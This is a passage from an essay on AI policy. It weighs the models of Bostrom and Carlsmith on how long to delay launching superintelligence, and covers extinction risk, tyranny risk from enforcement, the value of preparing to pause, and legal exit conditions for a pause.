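Bostrom's model gives no weight to people who have not been born. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Carlsmith considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission. If the long-term future matters most, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter less than the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered epidemic, destroys humanity during that time.

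Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to roughly 10 per cent over a century. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of it reduces the AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points if the long-term future matters most, or 1 percentage point if present people do. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

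The same assumptions give very different answers depending on whose interests count. The table is again based on research removing a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The middle columns use Bostrom's formula with his own death rates. The last two columns show the results if humanity's survival is the only goal, using Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent as the yearly risk from other causes.

| Initial AI risk | Best wait for present people | AI risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | AI risk at launch |
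|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 22 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 8 months | 19% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 9 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |

In 2021, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

The long waits in the table assume that nobody cheats and that enforcement is harmless. Suppose each year of controls adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The yearly loss from waiting is then 0.3 per cent, and with an initial AI risk of 10 per cent the best wait falls from 22 years to about 12. If the yearly chance of tyranny is 0.9 per cent, the best wait is about 16 months. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations can still oppose a long halt if they think it carries even a modest yearly risk of permanent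 tyranny.

The result of the earlier break-even example also depends on whose lives count. For somebody who counts only present people, five years of delay at 0.75 points a year is a loss of 3.75 points instead of 0.5. The controls would avert only 2.5 points of AI risk, so they would not be worthwhile even if tyranny were impossible. The same person would also see much less difference between a tyranny that lasts 80 years and one that lasts for ever, since both would cover the rest of their life.

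Most people probably care somewhat about both groups. That tends to support delaying launch by some years over launching immediately or halting for several decades, unless controls carry a high yearly risk of tyranny or research achieves very little.

The risk from waiting would exceed 0.1 points a year if other dangers, such as biological attacks, grew in the meantime. But Carlsmith doubts that superintelligence would remove those dangers at once, and if he is right, hurrying is less valuable.

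### Deciding without good numbers

When probabilities are this uncertain, it makes sense to prefer mistakes that people can correct. Nobody can reverse extinction or, by definition, a permanent tyranny. A government can usually lift a limit on training that proves unnecessary, although people will have died who might have lived. This favours some caution about AI, but only while the government can still be made to lift the limit.

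Bostrom compares the risks of several kinds of pause. If a leading company uses its lead to do more safety work, no agency has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if a political movement has made the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. An exemption for national security would make the moratorium more dangerous, because it would move AI into the military and make a coup easier. An international ban without such an exemption might avoid this problem, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it could become permanent, and its enforcement system might develop into a global tyranny.

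He also explains how a single authority might postpone superintelligence forever without meaning to. At each launch date, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may do the same. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide agreement would remove the competition.

Governments can get some of the benefit of controls by preparing to pause without pausing yet. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 40 per cent risk of extinction, and an 80 per cent chance that it is fairly safe, with a 2.5 per cent risk. The average risk is again 10 per cent. As before, controls cut this risk by a quarter but add 2 percentage points of risk from tyranny and delay.

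If governments impose the controls now, the average net benefit is half a point. If they wait for evidence and impose the controls only when AI is very dangerous, the controls avert 10 points of risk and add 2. AI is that dangerous in one case out of five, so the average net benefit is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. Waiting is better because governments avoid imposing controls in the four cases out of five where the controls would do more harm than good.

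The 1.1-point advantage of keeping the option to pause open is an upper limit, because clear evidence might arrive too late or leaders might ignore it. A chip register that makes a pause possible could also help an aspiring dictator. If preparing to pause created more than a 1.1 per cent chance of a tyranny as bad as extinction, governments would do better to impose the controls at once or give up the option. They can reduce that chance by starting with the parts that are hardest to abuse, such as equipment that measures power use, and adding off-switches only if there is stronger evidence of danger.

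Bostrom's models support making the decision depend on evidence. In one, developers repeatedly test a system whose risk they don't know. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which works better than any date fixed in advance. But the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The same applies to ending a pause. Carlsmith prefers to weigh each further year of delay, which under the break-even rule would mean lifting the restriction once the downsides of waiting another year, including the risk of tyranny, outweighed the reduction in AI risk. That rule would be hard to write into law because experts would disagree about every number. Governments could instead agree beforehand on the tests a system must pass, and make the restriction lapse unless an independent panel found each year that research was still making useful progress.

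A pause also needs political exit conditions, because its risks to freedom could grow even while the safety research was going well. For example, the law could suspend inspectors' access to data if a government used the data against an opposition party, postponed an election or defied a court order. A court or a foreign partner would need the power to trigger the suspension, since officials abusing the system would be unlikely to report themselves.
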